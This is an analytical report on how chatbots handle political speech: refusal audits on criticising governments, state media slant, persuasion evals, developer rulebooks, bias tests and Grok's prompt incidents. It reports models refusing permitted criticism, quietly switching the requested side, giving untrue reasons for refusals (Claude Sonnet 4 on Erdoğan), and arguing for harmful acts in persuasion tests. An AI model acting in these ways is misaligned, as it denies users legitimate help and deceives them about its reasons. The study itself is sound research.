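The finding that GPT-4o resisted posts against free speech principles rests on five questions. GPT-4o redirected four of the five "no" posts. Each headline produced between four and eight questions, so all five must have come from a single headline. The paper's example is whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. GPT-4o's reluctance to defend that suspension is weak evidence about how it would treat a post supporting a hate speech ban.

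The 22% figure has problems too. Greene and Shapiro told the models writing the questions to accept each headline's premise, so arguing "no" often meant rejecting that premise, and sometimes meant defending a position hardly anyone holds. For example, when asked to argue that event organisers shouldn't always prioritise safety, DeepSeek wrote that organisers who neglect safety are "playing with fire". They also told the models writing the posts not to answer the question directly, which may have made it easier to lose track of the requested side. Some redirection could therefore be confusion rather than a developer's policy.

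Using GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller problem. Its labels were 89% accurate when the researchers checked them against human coders, so its error rate is as large as some of the effects. But random errors would have affected every model, and Gemini's posts showed only 2% to 3% redirection. Judging errors could explain the gap between models only if GPT-4o mislabeled some models' posts, perhaps including its own, much more often than others'.

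### Criticising governments at home and abroad

The largest of these tests is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from July 2026. The Board rules on disputes over what Meta should allow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It tested ten models on five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

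For each place, the Board named four targets, such as a leader, an office or a ruling party, and made seven requests about each. It asked for two pieces of critical material, which were a protest flyer and a satirical poem. It also asked for three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target was doing a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The other two requests were for a justification of violence and for violent satire. The Board repeated every request five times, which would have produced 14,000 replies, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

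People labelled 1,090 of the replies, and the Board used those labelled replies to build automated classifiers for the rest. The classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample, so classification errors are unlikely to explain large differences. The Board counted evasions as refusals, including a poem with no criticism in it and a balanced answer to a yes-or-no question.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Those percentages come only from the flyers and poems, at most 4,000 replies. For opinions, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups, and for violent material it was above 90% for both. The difference in critical material also varied enormously between models:

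| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. If the overall averages weight all ten models equally, these two refused about 45% of requests about permissive places and 66% of those about restrictive ones.

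Across ten models, the refusal rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for criticism of repressive governments than for criticism of other governments. The gap was 43 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and the gaps for Llama, Gemini 3 Pro and the two DeepSeek models added up to 113. Those for Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and GPT-5.2 added up to one point. The Board's headline claim that models are more than twice as likely to refuse criticism of repressive governments is true of only five of the eight models in the table, and it understates the difference for all five. Llama refused none of the requests to criticize other governments and 30% of those to criticize repressive ones, while GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of requests whichever government was the target.

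Developers can evidently avoid the gap, since Google's two models behaved very differently. Text from the internet is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless the two models learned from very different collections. The Oversight Board suspects that weak associations from training text combine with stronger effects from later training, but says its test can't identify the cause.

Taiwan doesn't fit the Board's explanation well. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. The difference between Taiwan and the other permissive places was greatest for the two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers criticising President Lai Ching-te, the same number as for President Erdoğan of Turkey. Taiwanese law can't explain these refusals. The models may refuse more often when a subject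 seems delicate, and much of what people write about Taiwan concerns its conflict with China. Including Taiwan in the permissive group also narrows the average gap between the groups, which would otherwise be larger than 20 points.

With only five places in each group, the effect of speech laws is hard to separate from other things those places have in common, such as danger to protesters. When models answered that people shouldn't protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. A warning about risk could be useful to someone in Bangkok, but it is much less useful to someone planning a lawful demonstration in Brisbane, the Board's own example of a user who loses out. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but a model reached through a developer interface doesn't normally receive the user's location, so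 the test can't show that models would refuse a user identified as being in a free country.

The reasons the models gave were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer about Erdoğan, citing a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. This kind of refusal hides a position, and it is deceptive whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended it. A user who made only the first request would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

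A chatbot can answer willingly and still give a slanted answer. Both DeepSeek models answered every time that people shouldn't protest against Chinese authorities, and those replies count as fully open when only refusals are measured. Willingness can also vary greatly with the type of request. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and poem it was asked for, but it was among the models most reluctant to give a political opinion.

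The Board switched off the optional safety filters of the cloud services it used and told every model, in the system prompt, to follow the user's instructions exactly. Ordinary chatbots may therefore refuse more often than the tested models did. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, which is a reason to look closely at the results for Meta's model, Llama. They show no obvious favouritism, since Llama had one of the widest gaps. However, the Board has an interest in showing that its human rights approach, developed for social media, is also needed in AI.

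### The same question in another language

The Board asked all its questions in English, which makes the ten places easier to compare but leaves out the languages most of their residents use. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) examined other languages, but measured how favourably models described governments rather than how often they refused. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, gives an example from this research. ChatGPT said China isn't generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

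Waight and colleagues found that in a large public collection used to train models, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, closely matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests they had learned from the same material.

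The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving an openly available Llama model extra training on state media and comparing it with the original. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. This is good evidence that state media can slant a model's answers, because the researchers changed only the extra training.

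The evidence about commercial models is less direct. Nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Both results fit the explanation about training text, but other differences between languages could contribute. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

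The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, according to Tang. But if a country's censorship also shapes the answers that foreign companies' models give in that country's language, a refusal test in English will miss much of the problem. An answer in Chinese may be fluent and complete but still favor the government.

### When the same reply earns opposite scores

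Every test of openness described so far credits a model for writing what the user requested, but persuasion researchers sometimes treat the same willingness as a danger. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. The paper defines an attempt as content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

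The test uses three roles. The tested model receives a system prompt telling it to persuade users of a statement. A second model plays a user who strongly doubts the statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. A third model classifies each message as an attempt to persuade or not. The 600 statements fall into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder.

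Nearly every model tried to persuade on controversial issues. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined some of those requests. The models varied much more on the harmful statements. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100, but it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time overall and 81% on controversial issues. It was much worse at measuring how forceful an argument was. When the researchers told models to persuade at a particular strength on a 100-step scale, GPT-4o identified the right step about 2% of the time. Kowal and colleagues therefore record only whether a model tried to persuade, so a calm, accurate case and a manipulative one receive the same label.

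The conflict between APE and the free speech tests is clearest in the case of the hate speech ban. If a user requests a post supporting the ban and the model writes a good one, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues record a success for free expression. If a system prompt tells the model to win over a doubtful user and it makes the same arguments, APE records an attempt to persuade on a controversial issue. Training the model to refuse could therefore improve its result on APE but worsen its result on the free speech tests.

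Stance redirection makes the mismatch between the two kinds of test worse. If a model is told to argue for a ban and argues against it instead, it fails Greene and Shapiro's test. The judge in APE looks for an attempt to persuade the user of the assigned statement, so it would probably count the same reply as no attempt, which looks like restraint. Both kinds of test should penalize a model that switches sides without telling the user.

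The conflict doesn't extend to the plainly harmful statements, because free speech researchers aren't asking for arguments in favour of torture. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade on fewer than 10% of these statements, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them. Gemini's rate dropped to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one calling the exercise a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 25% with a setting that made the model reason for longer.

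A month after those results appeared, the Oversight Board tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it refused 30% of requests to criticise restrictive governments, including all five for flyers about the King of Cambodia. The prompts and settings differed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, the model often argued for mass murder and often refused to write a protest flyer. Its safeguards were therefore too permissive with some requests and too cautious with others, and neither kind of test alone would have revealed both problems.

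The tests also differ in who asks for the persuasion. In the free speech tests, the user requests an argument and knows it will be one-sided, while in APE the request comes from the system prompt and the person being persuaded has just disagreed. APE's setup resembles the chatbot with a secret instruction, and it is a better reason for concern than one-sidedness. But a post written openly for a user also reaches people who never asked for it, so who made the request isn't all that matters.

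A third question is whether a model tries to persuade when nobody has told it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed the instruction to persuade from APE's system prompts and tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. The model made no attempts to persuade on the plainly harmful statements. Making it more "evil" or more sycophantic didn't change its overall behaviour much. One small model can't represent the leading chatbots, but unlike the original APE, this test separates a chatbot's own tendency to persuade from its obedience to a customer's instructions.

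APE's definition of an attempt includes honest persuasion, so to score manipulation, researchers would also have to record whether the claims were true, whether the audience knew about the instruction, and whether the message exploited a weakness in their judgment. This information is harder to collect automatically than a yes-or-no label.

A researcher can test whether a model is even-handed by asking for a post supporting a hate speech ban and another opposing it, then comparing the responses. Even-handedness matters whether one regards advocacy as a service or a risk, and some developers now run such tests themselves. But these tests can't replace a count of refusals, because a model that refuses both requests also treats the two sides alike. Claude 2 did this on every dispute in 2024, refusing to write any of the posts.

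## The rules developers write for contested questions

In their published rules, leading developers now reject the even-handed refusals that Claude 2 gave in 2024. OpenAI (2025) told its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda", because silence helps people who are content with the status quo. Developers agree less about what models should do instead, partly because people use "neutral" to mean several different things.

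### Four ideas of neutrality

A chatbot can stay neutral by refusing to discuss a contested question with anyone. If it won't discuss hate speech laws, for example, it gives no direct help to the campaigns for or against them. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but users learn nothing about the subject from a refusal. Google took this approach to elections in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from answering many questions about candidates and voting.

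Neutrality can also mean equal treatment of paired requests. If one user asks for a post supporting a hate speech ban and another asks for a post opposing it, both should get equally well-argued posts. A tester can check this without deciding who is right about the ban.

A different standard, fidelity to evidence, requires a chatbot to report what the best evidence shows even when that helps one side. Suppose good studies found that hate speech laws had no effect on violence against minorities. A chatbot faithful to the evidence would tell this to supporters and opponents of the laws alike. A chatbot that aimed only at equal treatment might write a supporter a confident post claiming that the laws prevent attacks, as long as it was just as careless with the evidence when writing for an opponent.

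Under the last of the four ideas, a chatbot is neutral if it adopts whatever viewpoint its user chooses, as a speechwriter does. This works well when the user asks for a post, but badly when the user asks an open question, because a chatbot that guesses the user's opinion and repeats it is being sycophantic.

An answer can take a side and still be faithful to the evidence. A post supporting a ban can leave out the opposing case, as readers expect of advocacy, without inventing a statistic. A survey that gives each side two paragraphs can contain made-up facts in all four. A test that gives each answer a single score for bias doesn't separate taking a side from misusing evidence. It would need one score for the side an answer takes and another for how honestly it uses evidence, including whether it holds both sides' claims to the same standard of proof.

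### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

The argument that no chatbot can be fully neutral, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* defends, can be set out in four steps:

1. Any answer to a contested question leaves something out and uses words with associations. "Hate speech ban" and "censorship law" can describe the same bill.
2. Choosing what to include requires a standard for which arguments are relevant and which positions are respectable.
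3. People who disagree about the question often disagree about that standard too.
4. Every answer therefore favours somebody, and so does silence.

OpenAI's own standard illustrates the third step. Its 2025 rules instructed models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance varies by country. Hate speech laws have broad support in Germany and much less in the United States, so an answer with the right proportions for German readers would look slanted to Americans. A campaigner who thinks the public is wrong about free speech would object to using acceptance as a measure at all.

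The usual reply is that neutrality comes in degrees. The same paper takes this point from the philosopher Joseph Raz and looks for ways to approximate neutrality at three levels: the single answer, the behaviour of a whole system, and the range of chatbots available to the public. Someone who distrusts one chatbot can consult another, so a varied market can be more neutral than any product in it.

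This reply refutes the conclusion that developers may as well not try. Approximation works best for paired requests, where a tester can compare two posts and reduce the difference between them. It works less well for deciding which positions to pair. A chatbot that treats "ban hate speech" and "don't ban it" equally still leaves out people who want to repeal the laws against incitement.

### How the rulebooks handle the question and the post

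OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec with a version that has five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also dropped most of its rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Mowshowitz found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed.

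Under the 2025 text, OpenAI's models were to answer moral questions such as "Should the law ban hate speech?" by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives and giving the strongest arguments for each position, without taking a stance. The exception was for fundamental violations of human rights. If asked whether slavery should be legal, a model was simply to say that it is wrong. When a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's approved reply was to flip an imaginary coin.

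OpenAI's rules also allowed the one-sided post. The company's examples included an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader, with a reminder of the millions who died under him. A model that answered the request for a hate speech post with the opposing argument would therefore have broken the rules. The 2026 text gives another reason against such redirection. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows GPT to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

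Anthropic's constitution for Claude leads to similar results but relies more on character and judgment than on worked examples. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. If a user asks for its opinion on hate speech laws, Claude may acknowledge having one and politely decline to share it, whereas OpenAI's 2025 examples had the model deny having political beliefs.

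Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognise. Anthropic doesn't count this as dishonest, because both Claude and the user know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. The reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of values or unclear evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

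xAI has published system prompts instead of a long statement of principles. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt as it stood that month, told Grok to search for sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search, and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that had good empirical support. Grok could therefore survey the arguments about a ban and then endorse one side, which OpenAI and Anthropic discourage.

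The same prompt let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan reply to a subjective political question. This instruction was probably meant for demands such as "answer yes or no only", but it could also have led Grok to refuse to write a one-sided post. Grok 4 wrote every post that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues requested, but they made most of the requests without the chatbot's system prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how Grok applied the instruction.

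Google and Meta have published less detail. Google wants the Gemini app to follow users' directions and not to express its own opinions unless a user tells it to. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said that Llama should be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta's suggested system prompt told the model not to refuse political requests, since the model could help users express their opinions.

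| Developer | "Should the law ban hate speech?" | A post supporting a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 text) | Gives both sides, no stance | Writes it for a general audience |
| Anthropic | Gives both sides, may keep its own view private | Writes it |
| xAI (July 2025 prompt) | Looks at all parties' sources, may reach a conclusion | Unclear |
| Google | Gives no opinion unless the user asks for one | Writes it |
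| Meta | Gives both sides | Writes it |

The rules allow more than the chatbots did in the 2025 refusal tests, when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not supply many of the requested posts. The rules describe how developers intend their chatbots to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

### Posts aimed at particular people

The results change when the user names an audience, for example by asking for a post that will persuade Jewish students in London to support a ban. OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups, and neither users nor businesses could override that prohibition. One of OpenAI's examples was a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. That request involved no deceit or appeal to fear, so OpenAI was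 in effect treating targeting itself as a sign of manipulation.

OpenAI applied the rule even to users who asked the model to persuade them. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should offer facts relevant to his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y, but should not tailor an argument to him. Otherwise, OpenAI explained, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

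This restriction considerably limits free expression, because ordinary campaigning is full of targeted messages. A student union that wants Jewish members to support a bill will naturally write about their concerns. The evidence that the restriction has a large benefit is weak. In the *Levers* experiments, personal information made a chatbot barely more persuasive, while instructions to supply facts and evidence, which OpenAI allowed, added much more. Targeting does matter when a message exploits a weakness, as in OpenAI's example of a letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities. A rule against such exploitation would still let the student union write its post.

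OpenAI also uses its contracts with customers to limit political persuasion. According to its 2025 text, its usage policies banned political campaigning and lobbying, including the mass production of political messages, so the user who orders five hundred versions of a post could lose access. Anthropic had similarly broad rules until September 2025, when it narrowed them to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters for campaigns, so a campaign group that wants one honest leaflet is more clearly allowed to ask Claude for it.

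### When a business supplies the viewpoint

A business, like a user, can choose the viewpoint a chatbot argues. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved answer says no outright and then argues against it. OpenAI marked the balanced answer as a violation because it ignored the business's instruction. A company could similarly build a chatbot that tells every user hate speech laws are a mistake.

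Businesses often have good reasons to tell a chatbot to take a side. Someone using a civil liberties group's chatbot expects it to defend civil liberties, and a debating app has to argue against its user. It becomes a problem when users don't know about the instruction. By default, OpenAI's models were not supposed to quietly follow an instruction in a way that would mislead the user, and were supposed to acknowledge the conflict in broad terms if necessary. But a business could remove that protection by marking its instruction confidential.

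A user who then asked whether the chatbot had such an instruction would get a refusal. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes when a user probed for confidential information, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the information. The company considered such probing extremely rare in normal use, and warned that some forms of deception by businesses would break its usage policies. The ranking makes sense for instructions that contain details of a dangerous chemical, but it is much harder to defend for a hidden political slant, which a careful reader ought to ask about.

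ChatGPT itself had stronger protection. OpenAI said that outside customisation must not introduce biases into ChatGPT that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The gap was in other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, where users may not know which model they are talking to.

### How OpenAI tests for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that started with 100 topics drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded."

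A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political position;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question when the user hadn't asked for that;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower scores meant less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and strongly liberal ones produced more than strongly conservative ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification. The models rarely refused to answer.

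The results give some support to the argument that full neutrality is impossible, because even the reference answers OpenAI created to show what objectivity looks like didn't score zero for bias. OpenAI's opening statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" is therefore an aspiration at best.

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure looks small mainly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If political topics came up as often as in the Claude conversations that Velez and colleagues cite (5.75%), a rate of 0.01% would mean about one biased answer in every 575 political ones. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day could give up to 100,000 biased ones and still not exceed that rate.

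*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises the company for never defining bias and for concentrating on how ChatGPT behaves. The first criticism is a little unfair, since the five faults serve as a working definition. But they mostly concern how ChatGPT behaves in conversation, so an answer could avoid all five and still misstate both sides' evidence on hate speech laws equally.

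The test measures whether a model follows its developer's idea of objectivity, so it can't show whether that idea is fair. The grader counted a refusal as bias only if the Model Spec gave no valid justification for it. For example, GPT-5 was following the rule on targeted persuasion when it declined to write a post for Jewish students in London, so the refusal wouldn't have affected its score.

### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

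In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair set the same task from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers for depth, quality of argument and willingness to engage. The test also recorded refusals and whether an answer acknowledged opposing views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much. Anthropic published the test so that other developers could run it. The test is hard to dismiss as advertising because Anthropic's own models came third and fourth.

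Llama's low score seems to conflict with Meta's own results. Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of requests on debated topics, down from 7% for an earlier model, and that it refused one side but not the other less than 1% of the time. Both companies could be right, because Meta counted refusals and Anthropic compared the quality of answers. For example, a model could write a strong post against a hate speech ban and a weak one in favour without refusing either request.

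The choice of grader also affected Llama's result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, which differed most from the original grader on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, an important failure for someone who wanted a post. Anthropic found that human raters agreed with one another less often than the models did, so they didn't settle the matter either.

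The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets the whole exercise as a response to political pressure. Its evidence is that Anthropic's training rewards answers that respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing fits, because four months earlier President Trump had ordered federal agencies to avoid buying "woke" AI. But a political motive wouldn't make the test unsound, because the paired method would penalise a lean towards conservatives as readily as one towards liberals, provided the pairs are fair.

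### What a developer's own test cannot show

Both companies tested mainly American politics in English, and OpenAI excluded answers that relied on web search. Waight and colleagues found that models' answers favour some governments more in one language than another. An English test of Republican and Democratic positions would not detect this. Both companies also used their own models as the main graders. If post-training had taught a model to treat one side's vocabulary as neutral, a grader with the same training could easily miss the slant.

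Users may also see bias in answers that an automated grader rates as neutral. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most models' answers. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and Republicans became more interested in using the models.

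Agreement between the parties makes these judgments more credible than complaints from one side. But perceived slant measures how an answer sounds. A developer could improve its score by adding a friendly sentence about tradition, or by softening an accurate claim that one party dislikes. A drop in perceived slant is therefore an improvement only if accuracy hasn't also fallen.

Tests of whole rulebooks cover more rules but examine each one less closely. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking was scored as compliant 89% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, so adherence had stopped improving. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per point, so it gives little evidence about how well models follow any single rule on politics. Guo and Wolfe call it a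 "low-resolution view" and note that the prompts describe simple, everyday situations rather than attempts to trick the model.

In a similar check by outside researchers, *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 rules from the developers' published documents. It used each developer's own models to judge whether that developer's models followed its rules, and found gaps of up to 20%. Some models therefore fell short of a modest standard, since a developer's models should at least follow its rules as its own models interpret them.

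These tests all show how a model behaved under the instructions it had at the time. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and every user gets the new version at once.

### Grok and the effect of a single instruction

In an early example from February 2025, Grok's users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone. Users could find it because Grok's prompt was open to inspection, and xAI removed it after they pointed it out.

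The next change was more noticeable because it led Grok to make unrequested remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated its internal policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company restored the previous prompt. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* adds that the person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI didn't name them. The company promised stricter reviews and published Grok's prompts on GitHub.

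The July incident began with changes that xAI had approved. According to PolitiFact, Musk announced an improved Grok on 4 July, after complaining for weeks that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media". Over that weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised, and a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's output blocked over insults to President Erdoğan.

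xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, which included a line telling Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the prompts xAI had published. Willison reports that it wasn't in their history. Publishing prompts had let outsiders catch the February change, but it couldn't help them with text that xAI hadn't published. The company's copy of Grok 4's prompt from 13 July, after the incident, still encouraged politically incorrect claims, with the condition that they have empirical support.

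These incidents differ from an ordinary slant in training in their speed and reach. A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's line on South Africa has to persuade or replace editors and writers, some of whom may object in public. At xAI, one person could change Grok's answers overnight. All three changes were easy to detect because the results were crude. An instruction to give slightly better arguments against hate speech laws would have produced no strange replies for users to share, and the experiments with a secretly slanted chatbot suggest that many users wouldn't have noticed the slant.

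### How developers classify manipulation as a risk

Leading developers keep separate frameworks for the gravest dangers of their models, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's original framework from December 2023 listed persuasion among four risks that the company would track before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI limited tracking to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it removed persuasion, which it concluded didn't fit the revised framework's criteria. It said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

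Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how it tests for this. It measures efficacy, which is whether a model changes people's minds, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. The researchers tested propensity with and without an explicit instruction to manipulate. Counting tactics avoids a weakness of the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which gives honest and manipulative arguments the same label. The company also found that success in one area didn't predict success in another. For instance, models were least effective at harmful manipulation on health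 topics, so a reassuring result on dietary supplements can't be assumed to hold for elections.

The two classifications differ less in practice than they appear to. A chatbot that quietly favoured one side of the hate speech debate would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and probably below Google DeepMind's threshold too. That is reasonable for free expression, because a company that treated every persuasive political answer as a potential catastrophe would have a strong reason to suppress such answers. It also leaves ordinary political influence to the rulebooks, which the companies write, interpret and can change on their own.

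When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks, it dropped a commitment to measure how persuasive a model was before release, and a ban on campaigning doesn't produce that measurement. Usage rules also apply to customers, so they offer little protection when the developer adjusts the answers. A capability threshold wouldn't have caught the Grok changes either, because adding one line to an ordinary model's prompt was enough to change its answers.

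## How the United States government has tried to police slanted answers

Since July 2025, the US government has tried to influence the rules developers write for how their chatbots answer political questions, first as a customer and then as a regulator, a role in which it has less freedom.

### The government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and state uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

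As an exception to the neutrality principle, developers may build in a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it. A civil servant could ask for a one-sided post on hate speech laws, and a company could sell an agency a chatbot that openly favours one side, but a hidden instruction to do so would break the rule. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

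In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, and materials that help staff use it properly. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies that need more information can ask about post-training and tests for bias. The guidance sets no minimum neutrality score for models, so it relies mostly on paperwork and contract terms.

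An agency that buys a chatbot is choosing a tool for its own work, and the vendor can still sell a different one to everyone else. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which strongly oppose the government's later proposal, accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

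The government's freedom as a buyer has limits, though. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control what its money paid for, but not what the groups said elsewhere. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that officials generally can't end a contract because the contractor criticised them. By the same reasoning, an agency can turn down a slanted model but can't require the vendor to change its public chatbot. A vendor might still change both, because maintaining two versions costs money.

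The order's list of unwanted ideas is also one-sided. It includes "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A government may have political preferences about its own tools, but the list is much harder to defend as a standard for what private companies tell the public.

### From purchasing to consumer protection

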